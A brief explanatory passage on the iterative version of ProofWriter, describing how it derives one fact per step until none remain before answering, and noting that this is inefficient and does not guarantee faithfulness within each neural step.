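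The step-by-step version of ProofWriter is designed so that an answer backed by a proof comes from the steps in that proof. It derives one new fact, adds it to the premises and repeats until it can find no more. It only then looks for the question among the facts it has derived. Deriving everything first is inefficient. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens within a step, because a neural network still makes each one and could use a shortcut.
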